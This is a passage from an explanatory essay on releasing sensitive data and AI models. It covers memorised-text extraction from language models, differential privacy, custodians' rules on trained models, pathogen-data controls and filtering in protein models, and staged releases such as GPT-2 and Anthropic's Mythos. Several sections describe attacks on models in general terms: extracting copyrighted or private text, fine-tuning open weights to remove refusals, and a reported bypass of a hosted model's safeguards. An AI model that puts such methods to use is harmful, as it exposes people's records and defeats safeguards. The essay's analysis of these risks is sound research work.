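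Models also memorise some works far more than others, which an average doesn't show. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books. They calculated how likely each model was to reproduce passages of 50 tokens (words or parts of words) exactly. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 0.6 per cent of passages drawn at random from the whole collection, but almost all of *1984* and the first Harry Potter book.

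This table gives the percentage of two books that lies in passages a model would reproduce, on average, at least once in 100 attempts. All three models had Books3 in their training data.

| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89 | 0.38 |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.48 | 0.27 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40 | 0.34 |

The researchers also got Llama 3.1 70B to produce the entire 304-page Harry Potter book, with a 99.2 per cent match to the original. As a check, they tested Llama models on four books published after the models' training ended. They found nothing that counted as extraction apart from copyright notices and popular quotations.

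Famous books are probably easier to recover because pieces of them appear all over the internet. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) measured the effect of repetition. In its tests, between 1 and 2.2 per cent of outputs reproduced the true next 50 tokens of a training document. For the model Comma, the rate was 0.9 per cent when the passage appeared once in the training data and 48.5 per cent when it appeared ten or more times, though the second group had only 26 passages. For OLMo 3, the rate rose from 0.2 to 2.8 per cent.

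This is fairly reassuring for someone whose record appears once, but less so for a hospital with a million patients, because 0.9 per cent of them would be 9,000 people. Rates for ordinary text may not apply to medical records, and even if they do, an average doesn't show that any particular patient's record is safe.

*A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) found that the memorisation rate rose steadily with model size within a family and varied greatly between families. StarCoder had the highest rate, at nearly 10 per cent. OLMo 3 had a lower rate than OLMo 2 at the same size, but it had also trained on more text, so it may not have memorised fewer passages.

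Keeping the weights private doesn't fully prevent extraction either. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) recovered thousands of words of the first Harry Potter book, nearly verbatim, from all four hosted models it tested. The longest continuous passage was 9,070 words for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 821 for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The companies hosting these models can at least add filters when they learn of such a leak.

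Recovering text from a model takes far less computing than training one. The tests on the 200 books used 394 days of chip time, or about 9,500 hours, compared with 3.3 million hours for training the Llama 2 family. There were more than 3,000 tests, so each averaged about three hours.

But those researchers had the books and could check the results. A stranger looking for someone's medical record would have no original to compare with, and might not be able to tell a real record from an invented one. When Llama 3.1 70B failed to reproduce *Sandman Slim*, it wrote a plausible imitation that included the hero's correct name, which nobody had supplied. A model might likewise get a patient's diagnosis right while inventing the rest of the record. Tests for exact wording would miss that leak. An invented diagnosis could also hurt someone if an employer believed it.

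### Memorised text and predictable text

A model can sometimes produce a sentence from its training data without having memorised it, because the sentence is easy to guess. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, show that this can easily mislead researchers. An earlier method counted a famous quotation from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky as memorised by a model. The same method "extracted" a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training ended.

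Their remedy is to run the same test on similar text that the model never saw. They tried this with Wikipedia and OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public. The model correctly produced the last ten tokens of 7.54 per cent of passages from its training data and 1.84 per cent of comparable passages from outside it. About a quarter of the apparent memorisation was therefore probably good guessing.

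With longer passages, the same comparison shows that models memorise more than anyone can extract. For some books, a probability as low as 10⁻²⁷ was enough to indicate that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a 50-token passage, because comparable unseen text scored even lower. Nobody could make enough attempts to see such a passage appear, so the researchers would call text extractable only if it passes the comparison and is also almost certain to appear within a realistic number of attempts.

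The distinction between memorising and guessing matters less for privacy than for science. If a model correctly names someone's illness, the person is exposed either way. But the remedy differs, since deleting a record from the training data won't stop a model from guessing what the record said.

### Are weights compressed data?

Some critics describe a model's weights as a compressed copy of its training data, like a ZIP file. Lemley and Cooper think this is right in one technical sense. Predictable text takes fewer bits to store, so a model that predicts text well can compress it. The description also fits memorised passages, which survive training almost intact. They quote Cooper and Grimmelmann's reply to the writer Ted Chiang, who had called ChatGPT a blurry JPEG of the web: "not all parts of the JPEG are equally or completely blurry".

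Stable Diffusion is too small to hold recoverable copies of most of its training images, though it has room for a few. The former head of Stability AI, the company behind the model, spoke of squeezing 2 billion images into a file of 2 to 4 gigabytes. That is one or two bytes per image, and even a small photograph takes thousands.

Comparing a model to a ZIP file of its training data also fails because a model can do things the data can't. A ZIP file returns only what somebody put into it, but a face recogniser can encode unfamiliar faces, and a language model can answer a question nobody has asked before. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) separated memorised text from text a model could work out from common patterns. For four-token names, up to 90 per cent of the cases that ordinary tests counted as memorised were not. Larger models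 memorised more passages in total, but true memorisation generally made up a smaller share of what they reproduced.

Weights are better described as a capability with some fragments of data mixed in. German and British courts have disagreed on whether those fragments make the weights legally count as a copy. Nobody can list the fragments, and a publisher can't delete a record from the weights as they would delete a row from a table, because no record has weights of its own.

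A publisher may do better by acting before training. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) trained a classifier on the results of one fine-tuning run, then used it to predict which passages other runs would memorise from data outside its training set. A hospital could use such a tool to find the records most likely to be memorised and leave them out. This would reduce the risk but would not guarantee any patient's privacy.

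### Differential privacy

Differential privacy does offer a guarantee. It is the best-known form of the mathematically provable protection for which Narayanan and colleagues made an exception in their warning about released data. A training procedure M has this property if, for every pair of datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and for every set S of possible results:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

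Pr means probability, and M outputs the finished model. Adding or removing one person's record can hardly change how likely training is to produce any particular model. The number ε (epsilon) limits the change, and a smaller ε gives stronger protection. The number δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases that exceed the limit, and developers normally set it far below one divided by the number of people in the dataset.

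Suppose δ is zero and an insurer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a woman's record was in the training data. If ε is 0.1, studying the model can raise the insurer's estimate to at most 52.5 per cent. The limit rises to 73 per cent if ε is 1 and 99.97 per cent if ε is 8. At 8, she has almost no guaranteed privacy, although real attacks may fall well short of the limit.

At each training step, the usual method computes how each record would change the weights, caps the size of each change, and adds random noise to the total before updating the weights. Because this limits any single record's influence on the model, it protects against both membership inference and extraction. The protection also holds against attacks that nobody has invented yet.

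Adding noise to hide individuals usually makes a model less accurate. The noise also hides rare patterns, so the model may become worse at recognising a rare disease or serving a small ethnic group. Developers can recover some of the accuracy with more data or computation, but a hospital with few patients may have neither.

The guarantee normally covers one record, and it weakens if the same person appears many times or if close relatives with similar genomes are in the dataset. It also doesn't hide facts about groups. If a model learns that a gene variant raises the risk of cancer, an insurer can apply that finding to everyone with the variant, including people who were never in the study.

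Differential privacy reduces the risk that a model's weights will expose people in the training data, a risk that releasing the dataset also carries. But it does almost nothing to make the model less capable of dangerous tasks, because a model can learn a hazardous technique that appears in dozens of papers without relying heavily on any one of them.

### How data custodians treat trained models

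Some organisations that hold sensitive data already treat models trained on it as data. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) gives approved researchers access to human genomic data under an agreement that forbids them to pass it on. NIH's March 2025 notice, *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications*, applies the agreement to generative models trained on the data and classes these models, including their weights, as "Data Derivatives".

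Researchers may still train such a model if NIH has approved that use. They may share it only with collaborators who are also approved users, and they must not keep it after the project closes, though they can apply to renew the project. The notice describes these terms as interim until NIH issues further guidance. Two months later, in its *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025), NIH asked for ways to prevent leaks while still encouraging innovation.

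All of Us, an NIH programme that collects health information and DNA from volunteers, keeps its data in a trusted research environment, a secure platform where approved users analyse records without taking them away. According to the All of Us Research Program's *Policy Questions*, researchers can't export any model trained on data about individual participants, even if the model isn't generative or the data isn't genomic. They can share such models with one another inside the platform, and they can export a model trained only on summary data that reveals no group of fewer than 20 people.

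The National Academies attribute the restriction to concern about losing control of the data. That concern is reasonable, because an exported model could contain recoverable records and nobody could get it back. But the rule, read literally, is broad enough to stop a researcher from exporting a risk score made of ten numbers calculated from 100,000 patients, even though ten numbers are too few to contain anyone's medical history. It would also keep useful diagnostic models from helping patients in ordinary hospitals.

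Other custodians decide case by case. HIC's *Disclosure control of AI/ML models* sets out the rules of the Health Informatics Centre (HIC) in Dundee, Scotland, which also runs a trusted research environment. HIC requires a risk assessment and a technical review before a researcher can take a model out, and it can refuse. It also checks incoming models and may ask for evidence that they contain no embedded data.

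A review of this kind would allow the release of the ten-number risk score, but it is much harder to do well for a large model. Failing to extract records from a model doesn't show that they aren't there, and newer tests have repeatedly found memorised text that older ones missed. A model that passes in 2026 might fail in 2030, when its copies can no longer be recalled. All of Us avoids this problem by exporting nothing, but this limits research.

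In December 2025 NIH published a draft policy that may change which human data need controlled access. The draft includes faceprints and other templates that biometric systems create, so it would protect some numbers derived from people as well as the original records. In its comments on the draft, AMIA (2026), an American health informatics association, urged NIH to explicitly support AI development, but inside controlled-access environments.

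Differential privacy could justify releasing some models, because its guarantee doesn't depend on which attacks a reviewer thought to try. NIH's 2025 notice makes no exception for models trained this way. An exception would need to set a maximum ε, since a developer could otherwise claim differential privacy with a value too high to protect anyone.

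## Pathogen data, and whether withholding it makes open weights safer

Pathogen data is the clearest case of data that is hazardous without naming anyone. Differential privacy doesn't address this hazard, because it protects the people whose records are in a dataset. Pathogen data includes the genetic sequences of viruses, the structures of their proteins, and functional data, which records what a virus or one of its parts does, such as which species it can infect.

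The usual protections for faces and health records don't work for pathogen data. Removing names doesn't make a virus dataset less dangerous, and nobody has a personal entry to delete. The people at risk are everyone a dangerous new virus might infect. Rules written for privacy therefore tend to miss this kind of data. The National Academies point out that NIH's main policies on sharing genomic data, from 2007 and 2014, dealt mostly with human privacy and not with the biosafety problems that bacterial or viral data could create.

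Pathogen data can also do much of its harm through a model trained on it. A person can read and follow a recipe but would learn little from reading thousands of measurements of how small changes affect a viral protein. A model trained on those measurements may be able to predict the effect of a change that nobody has tested.

### The Biosecurity Data Levels

In 1975 geneticists met at Asilomar to discuss the safety of combining DNA from different organisms. After a conference marking the meeting's fiftieth anniversary, more than 100 researchers endorsed a call to keep AI from contributing to bioweapons, partly by controlling access to data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) developed the idea of controlling data into a framework of five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs). Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* reports that the researchers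 endorsed this framework, but the paper's companion article in *Science*, *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), says they endorsed only the general call.

| Level | What the data could teach a model | Access | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not covered below | Open | Optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed | Logs of use, limits on bulk downloads, alerts for unusual behaviour |
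| BDL-2 | Traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals, such as which species they infect | Users with an accredited identity | Physical security keys, hidden marks for tracing leaks |
| BDL-3 | Traits of viruses likely to infect humans, such as how easily they spread | Approved uses only | Work inside a trusted research environment, decoy records |
| BDL-4 | What could make a potential pandemic virus worse than its known natural forms | Screening in advance | Further identity checks, monitoring shared between institutions |

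Each level keeps most of the safeguards of the one below it. A dataset's level depends on what the data might enable a model to do, which isn't the same as how dangerous the virus is to handle. The levels are named after laboratory biosafety levels, but work in a level 3 laboratory doesn't necessarily produce BDL-3 data.

Bloomfield and colleagues want no restrictions on the vast majority of biological data, which they put in BDL-0. *Bioinfohazards*, the Cognitive Revolution's notes to a podcast interview with Jassi Pannu, the *Science* article's senior author, puts the share that would face extra restrictions at about 1 per cent. That estimate describes data connecting pathogens' sequences to dangerous properties, which best matches the top three levels. BDL-1 also includes ordinary viral genomes, which laboratories produce in large numbers when they track diseases, so the full restricted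 share could be higher.

The scheme applies only to new data, and some of its safeguards don't work well yet. A hidden mark may not survive edits to the data, and the researchers concede that keeping sensitive data masked while people work on it may be impossible.

### Who would classify the data

Bloomfield and colleagues want the US Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board of experts in AI, biology, security, law and ethics. The scientist leading a project would use the board's rules to classify its data before collecting any, and a local or regional committee would check the classification. The board would review the most worrying kinds of experiment itself.

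The design responds to complaints about earlier research rules. NIH committees can take months to decide who may use human genetic data, and scientists have little chance to appeal, so the new system would have deadlines and an independent appeal body. NIH also funds much of the research it oversees, so the researchers want a neutral regulator. Many US rules apply only to laboratories that take government money, but the board's would also cover private companies, which currently have no duty to put their data in national repositories and are responsible for its security themselves.

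The researchers also want clear rules. They criticise existing policies for asking scientists whether an experiment is "reasonably anticipated" to make a pathogen more infectious, a question two scientists could easily answer differently. Their own levels have the same fault for now, because they depend on whether data is "reasonably anticipated" to teach a model certain properties. The researchers acknowledge that the board would have to replace these descriptions with specific virus families, types of measurement and quantities of data.

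### The outbreak exception

Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions on data about a pathogen while it is causing a serious outbreak, because fast sharing saves lives. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post by an admirer of the scheme, tests this exception against early 2020. Scientists published the first genome of the new coronavirus on 10 January, before most governments had begun an emergency response. Moderna and BioNTech were using the early data to choose vaccine candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Some of that data covered how the virus enters human cells and evades antibodies, and would probably have been classified as BDL-3 or BDL-4.

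An expert panel would have had to decide whether to lift the restrictions before anyone knew how bad the outbreak would be, and it might not have convened in time. One solution would be to lift the restrictions automatically when doctors find a new pathogen spreading among people, and let the panel decide later whether to restrict further data.

Data published under an automatic exception can't be recalled when the emergency ends, so the panel could restrict only what laboratories produced afterwards. But a delay could lead to deaths within weeks, while the extra risk from sharing is uncertain and may never lead to an attack. That favours a generous exception, even though each outbreak would permanently add to the hazardous data in public.

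### Why control new data?

The argument for the levels has four steps:

1. What a biological model can do depends on the kind of data it learned from.
2. Computing power and training code are widely available, so controlling them would not stop many people.
3. The most worrying data takes money and expertise to produce, and much of it doesn't exist yet.
4. New data is therefore one of the best places to put controls.

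The second step is more plausible for specialised biological models than for AI in general. These models are usually much smaller than leading language models, and their developers typically publish the weights. A protein model with 3 billion weights is less than a hundredth of the size of Llama 3.1 405B.

The third step is that the controls would matter most for people who might be able to build a pathogen but could not afford the large experiments needed to find out which changes make one worse. A government with its own laboratories could produce the data itself, and someone with no laboratory skills would struggle to make a virus even with the data. Nobody knows how many people fall between the two. The group may grow, since Yassif, a biosecurity specialist writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, expects biological models to become much easier for non-experts to use as developers combine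 them with general AI agents.

Developers already act on the first step when they filter data, leaving chosen material out of training so that the model doesn't learn from it. Evo 2, an open-weight model of DNA, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect complex organisms. The open version of ESM3, a protein model, was trained without viral proteins. Both models did poorly on tests involving viruses. Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can remove an added safety check or train the model to stop refusing requests. Filtering is attractive for these models because one that has never learned a skill doesn't need such safeguards to prevent its use.

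Evo 2's poor scores aren't enough to determine how much the filter contributed, because nobody knows how well the same model would have done without the filter. Measuring the effect requires training matching models with and without the excluded data.

### An experiment with protein models

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. The team included researchers from Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute. They used the design of ESM-2, a widely used protein model. Scientists write a protein's chain of amino acids as a string of letters, and ESM-2 learns by predicting hidden letters in these strings.

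The team trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, on a large public database of proteins. They used the whole database for some models and filtered versions for others. The narrowest filter removed only the proteins of viruses that infect humans, and the broadest removed all viral proteins and their close relatives. Every model trained for the same number of steps. The team then tested the models on viral and non-viral proteins, hoping that filtering would worsen results only on the viral ones.

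In the first test, the models predicted hidden amino acids. Their loss was the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct amino acid. At 650 million weights, the widest filter raised the loss on viral proteins by 0.161. The filtered model therefore typically gave the correct amino acid a probability about 15 per cent lower than the unfiltered model did, since e^(−0.161) is about 0.85. On non-viral proteins, filtering changed the loss by no more than 0.008 at any model size, which changes the probability by less than 1 per cent.

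In the second test, the models ranked mutations by their effect on a protein, and the researchers compared each ranking with laboratory measurements, using a correlation that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none. Filtering lowered the correlation for viral proteins by 0.068 at 650 million weights and 0.124 at 3 billion, but had no statistically significant effect on the smaller models. From the smallest size to the largest, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 in unfiltered models but only 0.071 in models trained without viral proteins. For non-viral proteins, it rose by about 0.23 in both.

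The third test was predicting which distant parts of a protein touch when it folds. With all viral proteins removed from the training data, accuracy on viral proteins fell by 1.70 percentage points for the model with 650 million weights and by 2.80 points for the model with 3 billion. Accuracy on non-viral proteins rose slightly.

The filters had to remove surprisingly little of the database, from 0.11 per cent for the narrowest to 4.8 per cent for the widest. At 650 million weights, the narrowest filter still had nearly two-thirds of the widest one's effect on the first test. But the gap between them grew with model size, and the team didn't train a narrowly filtered model at 3 billion weights, so a narrow filter may not be enough for larger models.

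The averages also hide large differences between virus families. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for most of the decline at 3 billion weights. In the mutation test, they were the only family for which the researchers could be confident of any decline. A developer who saw only the average might think the filter had weakened the model on every dangerous virus, when it had hardly affected some families.

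The results are also limited because the team trained each model only once and tested a single design, which does worse on viral proteins than some others. None of the tests measured whether a model could help someone cause harm, and Maiwald and colleagues note that no benchmark yet connects scores like these to biological risk for models of this type.

### When one release depends on another

Filtering pathogen data out of an open model's training set doesn't protect against someone who has that data and can train the model on it, so the safety of the weights depends on how the data was released.

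Neither publisher controls the whole risk, which complicates the comparison between releasing datasets and releasing models. A developer might filter a model carefully and publish it in 2026, and a laboratory might then publish the missing data in 2028, when the developer can't recall the weights. The laboratory may have judged its data harmless because it didn't know that a suitable model was available. An estimate of the marginal risk of either release should therefore account for what others are likely to publish later.

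Bloomfield and colleagues argue that if governments controlled the most dangerous data, there would be less reason to worry about publishing model weights, and some models would need less elaborate safeguards. Scientists would give up free access to a small amount of data but could keep sharing most models.

The experiment gives this idea some support. In the model with 650 million weights, leaving out some virus families mostly harmed predictions about those families and had little effect on others, so the model apparently needed examples from a family to do well on it. Maiwald and colleagues call this encouraging for data controls, since withholding one family's data could protect against models of that family even if data on other families stayed open. But they tested controls on sequences, whereas Bloomfield and colleagues are most worried about functional data.

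Bloomfield and colleagues would also keep some model weights private. Researchers could train models on restricted data inside a trusted research environment but could not export the weights if the data was highly hazardous. Only people with access to that environment could then use a model trained on BDL-4 data to design better vaccines. Developers could still openly release models trained on filtered data.

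### The National Academies' objections

In 2025 the National Academies argued against a biosecurity strategy based on keeping data out of AI training. Their first objection was that nobody can define risky data well enough in advance, because it is hard to tell which features of the training data lead a neural network to a particular prediction. For example, the data that helps a model predict that a change would make a virus more harmful may also help it predict that a modified virus can safely carry a vaccine's ingredients into the body. They concluded that developers can't pick out the few records that matter and would have to exclude large amounts of data.

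Their second objection was that broad exclusion would harm research. The best models build on broad training, so leaving out large parts of biology would make them worse at everything that depends on it. The National Academies consider good biological data a national asset and recommend that research agencies fund more public datasets for training AI.

The protein experiment partly answers both objections. Removing whole groups of viruses was enough to lower performance on viral proteins, so the filter didn't need to identify individual risky records. These groups were a small part of the database, and the models performed almost as well on other proteins. But the experiment doesn't solve the vaccine problem. People who design vaccines need models that make accurate predictions about viruses, and the experiment counted any decline on viral proteins as success. It didn't test whether a filter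 can block harmful predictions about a virus while preserving useful ones.

Controlled access is a better answer to that problem than filtering, because vaccine researchers could still apply for the restricted data and train their own models on it. The National Academies note that well-managed scientific data can have access controls. *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy* (Judd, 2026) presents managed access as a way to help innovation, because American biological data is now scattered among institutions in incompatible formats.

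Applying takes time, though, and not everyone will get approval. Rosetta Commons' *Debating the balance between model openness and biosecurity guardrails* (2026) summarises the concern that badly designed safeguards would most hurt researchers with few resources, who rely on open software to study disease. A laboratory in a poor country may be closest to the next outbreak and have the least help with security paperwork. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to pay for a shared secure platform that small laboratories could use, but this might not help laboratories abroad.

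Many scientists also think biological AI helps defenders more than attackers, since the same tools can speed up the development of treatments and diagnostic tests. Making and testing a pathogen is still difficult, and designs that look good on a computer often fail in the laboratory. In one experiment that Rosetta Commons describes, novices with language models did no better at physical laboratory tasks than novices using ordinary internet resources. In other experiments, people with little training matched or beat PhD-level scientists at troubleshooting laboratory methods, so the barrier may be lower for some steps than for others.

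Good data connecting a pathogen's genes to traits such as how easily it spreads is also scarce. People use this as a reason not to worry, because models have little to learn from, but it is also the best reason to act early, while controls on this data could still make a difference.

The strongest scientific objection to the levels may be that functional data matters less than they imply. Bloomfield and colleagues rank it above plain sequences because they doubt that a model can work out what a virus does from its genome alone. They acknowledge that several models already use sequences alone to predict how well viruses survive and reproduce. The unfiltered models in the protein experiment also learned only from sequences, and the larger ones ranked viral mutations better. If larger models can learn enough from sequences, the levels would restrict the wrong data, and Bloomfield and colleagues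 say they would have to revise them.

### Data that is already public

Much of the data these controls might have covered is already public. Maiwald and colleagues took all their sequences from public sources and note that most of the relevant data for protein models is in the public domain. They published their findings but withheld their models, filtered data and some of their code. Pannu told Axios that some developers now exclude viral data based on their own best guesses, because there is no expert-backed guidance on which data is risky.

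Yassif replies that future models will need very large datasets that nobody has produced yet. She would leave existing data alone, because removing it from the internet would probably fail and could harm public health systems that use it. This is reasonable, but it means the controls can't make today's filtered models safer against people who already have the viral sequences. The controls could still keep future open models from gaining skills that depend on new data, provided that old data and better training methods don't become an adequate substitute.

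The controls would also have to start before the data appears. In December 2025 Pannu (2025) asked Congress to have the White House science office, OSTP, write a targeted framework for biological data. In July 2026 the White House issued a policy that stops federal funding for certain high-risk biological research. The policy also has OSTP convene a group of agencies to monitor AI developments, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). A month later the Belfer Center's *Deterrence by Resilience* recommended a federal office for biological data and wider access controls on high-risk datasets.

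A bipartisan group in Congress introduced the Web of Biological Data Act in June 2026 to give American researchers easier access to high-quality biological data, according to NSCEB's *Congress Takes Steps to Make Biological Data a Strategic National Resource* (2026). Easier access is compatible with withholding dangerous pathogen data if someone classifies the data before it goes into a shared system.

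## Staged release, and whether data can be staged

Classifying material before release works only if experts can tell in advance what is dangerous. When they can't, a publisher may prefer staged release, starting with a smaller version or a smaller audience and deciding about the rest later. Developers have staged model releases since 2019, but staging data is harder.

### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights that could continue almost any passage of text. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company withheld the full model because people might use it to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text on a large scale. It released only the smallest of four models at first, and withheld the training code and the training data, which came from 8 million web pages. OpenAI released the larger models over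 the next nine months.

| 2019 | Weights in the model | Released with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Text generated by all four sizes, and a subset of the training data |
| August | 774 million | A template agreement for sharing models with partners |
| November | 1.5 billion | A detector for text written by GPT-2 |

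OpenAI used the time to study the risks, and gave four research groups early access to the larger versions. One group, at Cornell University, asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing out of 10. The three larger models scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91. OpenAI took the small difference between the last two scores as a reason to release the largest model. Another group showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda.

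The company also watched public forums for signs of misuse. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) report in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that the company found people discussing misuse but nobody writing code for it. They acknowledge that such monitoring could easily miss governments and sophisticated criminals.

OpenAI could have stopped its own release at any stage, but it couldn't stop others from replicating GPT-2. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had done so. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues released their own 1.5-billion-weight version for others to use and improve before OpenAI released the original. Other developers had released larger models by November. OpenAI completed the last stage partly to give the field an example of a full staged release.

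Withholding the training data achieved even less. Keeping a dataset private does little good if its contents are already public and people know how it was collected. *Better language models and their implications* explained that OpenAI had collected pages linked from Reddit posts with at least three points from users. Gokaslan and Cohen, then graduate students at Brown University, built a substitute called OpenWebText. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) reports that it was the most downloaded of 20,000 datasets on Hugging Face early that year, with about 1.2 million downloads in February.

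*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) says OpenAI staged the release to buy time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. The nine-month delay gave researchers time, but we can't conclude that it prevented any harm, since the largest model caused no known disaster after its release.

### From smaller models to smaller audiences

Later developers more often staged releases by gradually widening access than by releasing progressively larger models. In 2022 Stability AI offered Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release began, whereas serious research on a system's social effects generally takes weeks, months or even years.

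In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the organisations were to use it to repair important software before attackers had anything similar. By early June they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic was adding about 150 more organisations, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

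On 9 June Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public under the name Claude Fable 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes its main safeguard, which passes risky requests about subjects such as hacking and biology to a weaker model. Only a week earlier, Anthropic had written that it had not yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release and knew of no other developer that had. This makes it hard to judge how much the restricted stage contributed to the decision.

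Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals. In response, the company switched off Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5 for every customer. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says officials seemed to believe that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards, but argues that the method revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic restored Fable 5 about two weeks later (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

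Whether or not the order was justified, Anthropic could carry it out only because it had never published the weights.

Other hosted models now have several levels of access at once. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes one level for everyone, a second for verified security staff and a third for specialised work such as authorised test attacks. Users with more access get fewer refusals but must pass stricter identity checks. OpenAI expects to widen access as its checks improve, but even users at the highest level don't receive the weights.

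### The value of waiting

Economists studying the environment worked out the reasoning behind such delays in the 1970s. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher published one version in 1974. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain outcomes with their average will take irreversible steps too often, even if they don't mind risk, because the average leaves out what they could learn by waiting.

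The same reasoning applies to a release in a simple example with two periods:

1. A release brings a benefit b in each period.
2. There is a probability p that it is dangerous, in which case it does a total harm D, which is larger than b.
3. Waiting for one period gives up the first b but reveals whether the release is dangerous. The publisher then releases only if it is safe.

Releasing now is worth 2b − pD on average. Waiting is worth (1 − p)b, because the publisher gets one period's benefit if the release turns out to be safe and nothing otherwise. Releasing now is therefore better only if 2b − pD > (1 − p)b, which simplifies to:

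b/D > p/(1 + p)

If b = 13, D = 100 and p = 0.2, releasing now is worth 26 − 20 = 6 and waiting is worth 0.8 × 13 = 10.4, so waiting is better. The rule gives the same answer, since b/D is 0.13, which is less than p/(1 + p), about 0.167. A publisher who considered only releasing now or never would compare 6 with 0 and release. OECD's *Quasi-option value* defines the value of waiting as its advantage over the better of those two choices, so here it is 10.4 − 6 = 4.4.

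The example assumes that waiting always reveals the danger. If waiting revealed nothing, the publisher would face an expected benefit of 13 and an expected harm of 20 after one period, and would never release. Waiting would then be worth 0, while releasing now would still be worth 6.

If a test caught half of all dangerous releases and raised no false alarms, waiting would be worth 10.4 − 0.1 × 87 = 1.7. Here 0.1 is the chance that the release is dangerous and the test misses it, and 87 is the harm minus one period's benefit. With these numbers, waiting is better only if the test catches at least three-quarters of dangerous releases. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, argues more generally that postponing a decision gains nothing unless the decision maker learns from the delay and can still choose afterwards.

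Staging a model's release is a compromise between the two choices in the example, because a limited release brings some of the benefit immediately and may teach the developer more than private testing would. Staging assumes that the early stage gives useful warning about later ones and that the developer can still prevent later harm. Competitors weaken the second assumption. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months and warned that those companies might release them without safeguards.

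Waiting can still help in that case. If defenders repair their software during the delay, the eventual release does less harm, whoever makes it. The formula leaves out this benefit, which is largely missing for data on faces and genomes because people can't change them in response.

### Releasing a subset

A publisher can hold back part of a dataset as easily as a developer can hold back a larger model. The smallest GPT-2 wrote less convincingly than the largest, so it was less useful to anyone who wanted to deceive people. But if a hospital with a million patients publishes the records of 10,000, it exposes fewer people, and each of them suffers as much as if it had published everything. These patients also can't rely on an attacker doubting a match, because the method of Rocher and colleagues estimates how likely a match is to be correct.

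A subset has some research value. Averages calculated from a random 1 per cent of the records have about ten times the error of averages from all of them, which may still be accurate enough to show whether the full dataset is worth having. The publisher might also learn from releasing a subset how easily people can be identified, but it could learn this without exposing anyone by first paying a trusted team to attempt re-identification.

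If a published subset of a dataset caused no apparent harm for nine months, that would also be weak evidence that the rest was safe. Twenty years after AOL released its users' search histories, researchers used an AI agent to identify more of the people in them. A model can cause delayed harm too, but its developer can test it on dangerous tasks before release, while a dataset's publisher can't test it against tools that don't exist yet.

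The objection is weaker for hazardous knowledge that doesn't identify anyone. A first batch of pathogen data could be harmless as a whole, and scientists could study what models learn from it before anyone released more. The publisher would have to choose the batch by its content rather than its size, because even a little data can matter a great deal. In the protein experiment, the narrowest filter removed very little data but still worsened predictions about viral proteins.

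### Coarser and synthetic versions

A coarser version of a dataset is the closest equivalent to a smaller model, since it reduces the risk to everyone in the dataset. A hospital could publish each patient's decade of birth instead of the full date, and region instead of postcode. If nothing went wrong, it could publish more detail later.

One extra detail can make a match between a record and a person almost certain, as Governor Weld's number of children would have done. So even if a coarse version of a dataset proves safe, that is poor evidence that the next, more detailed version will be.

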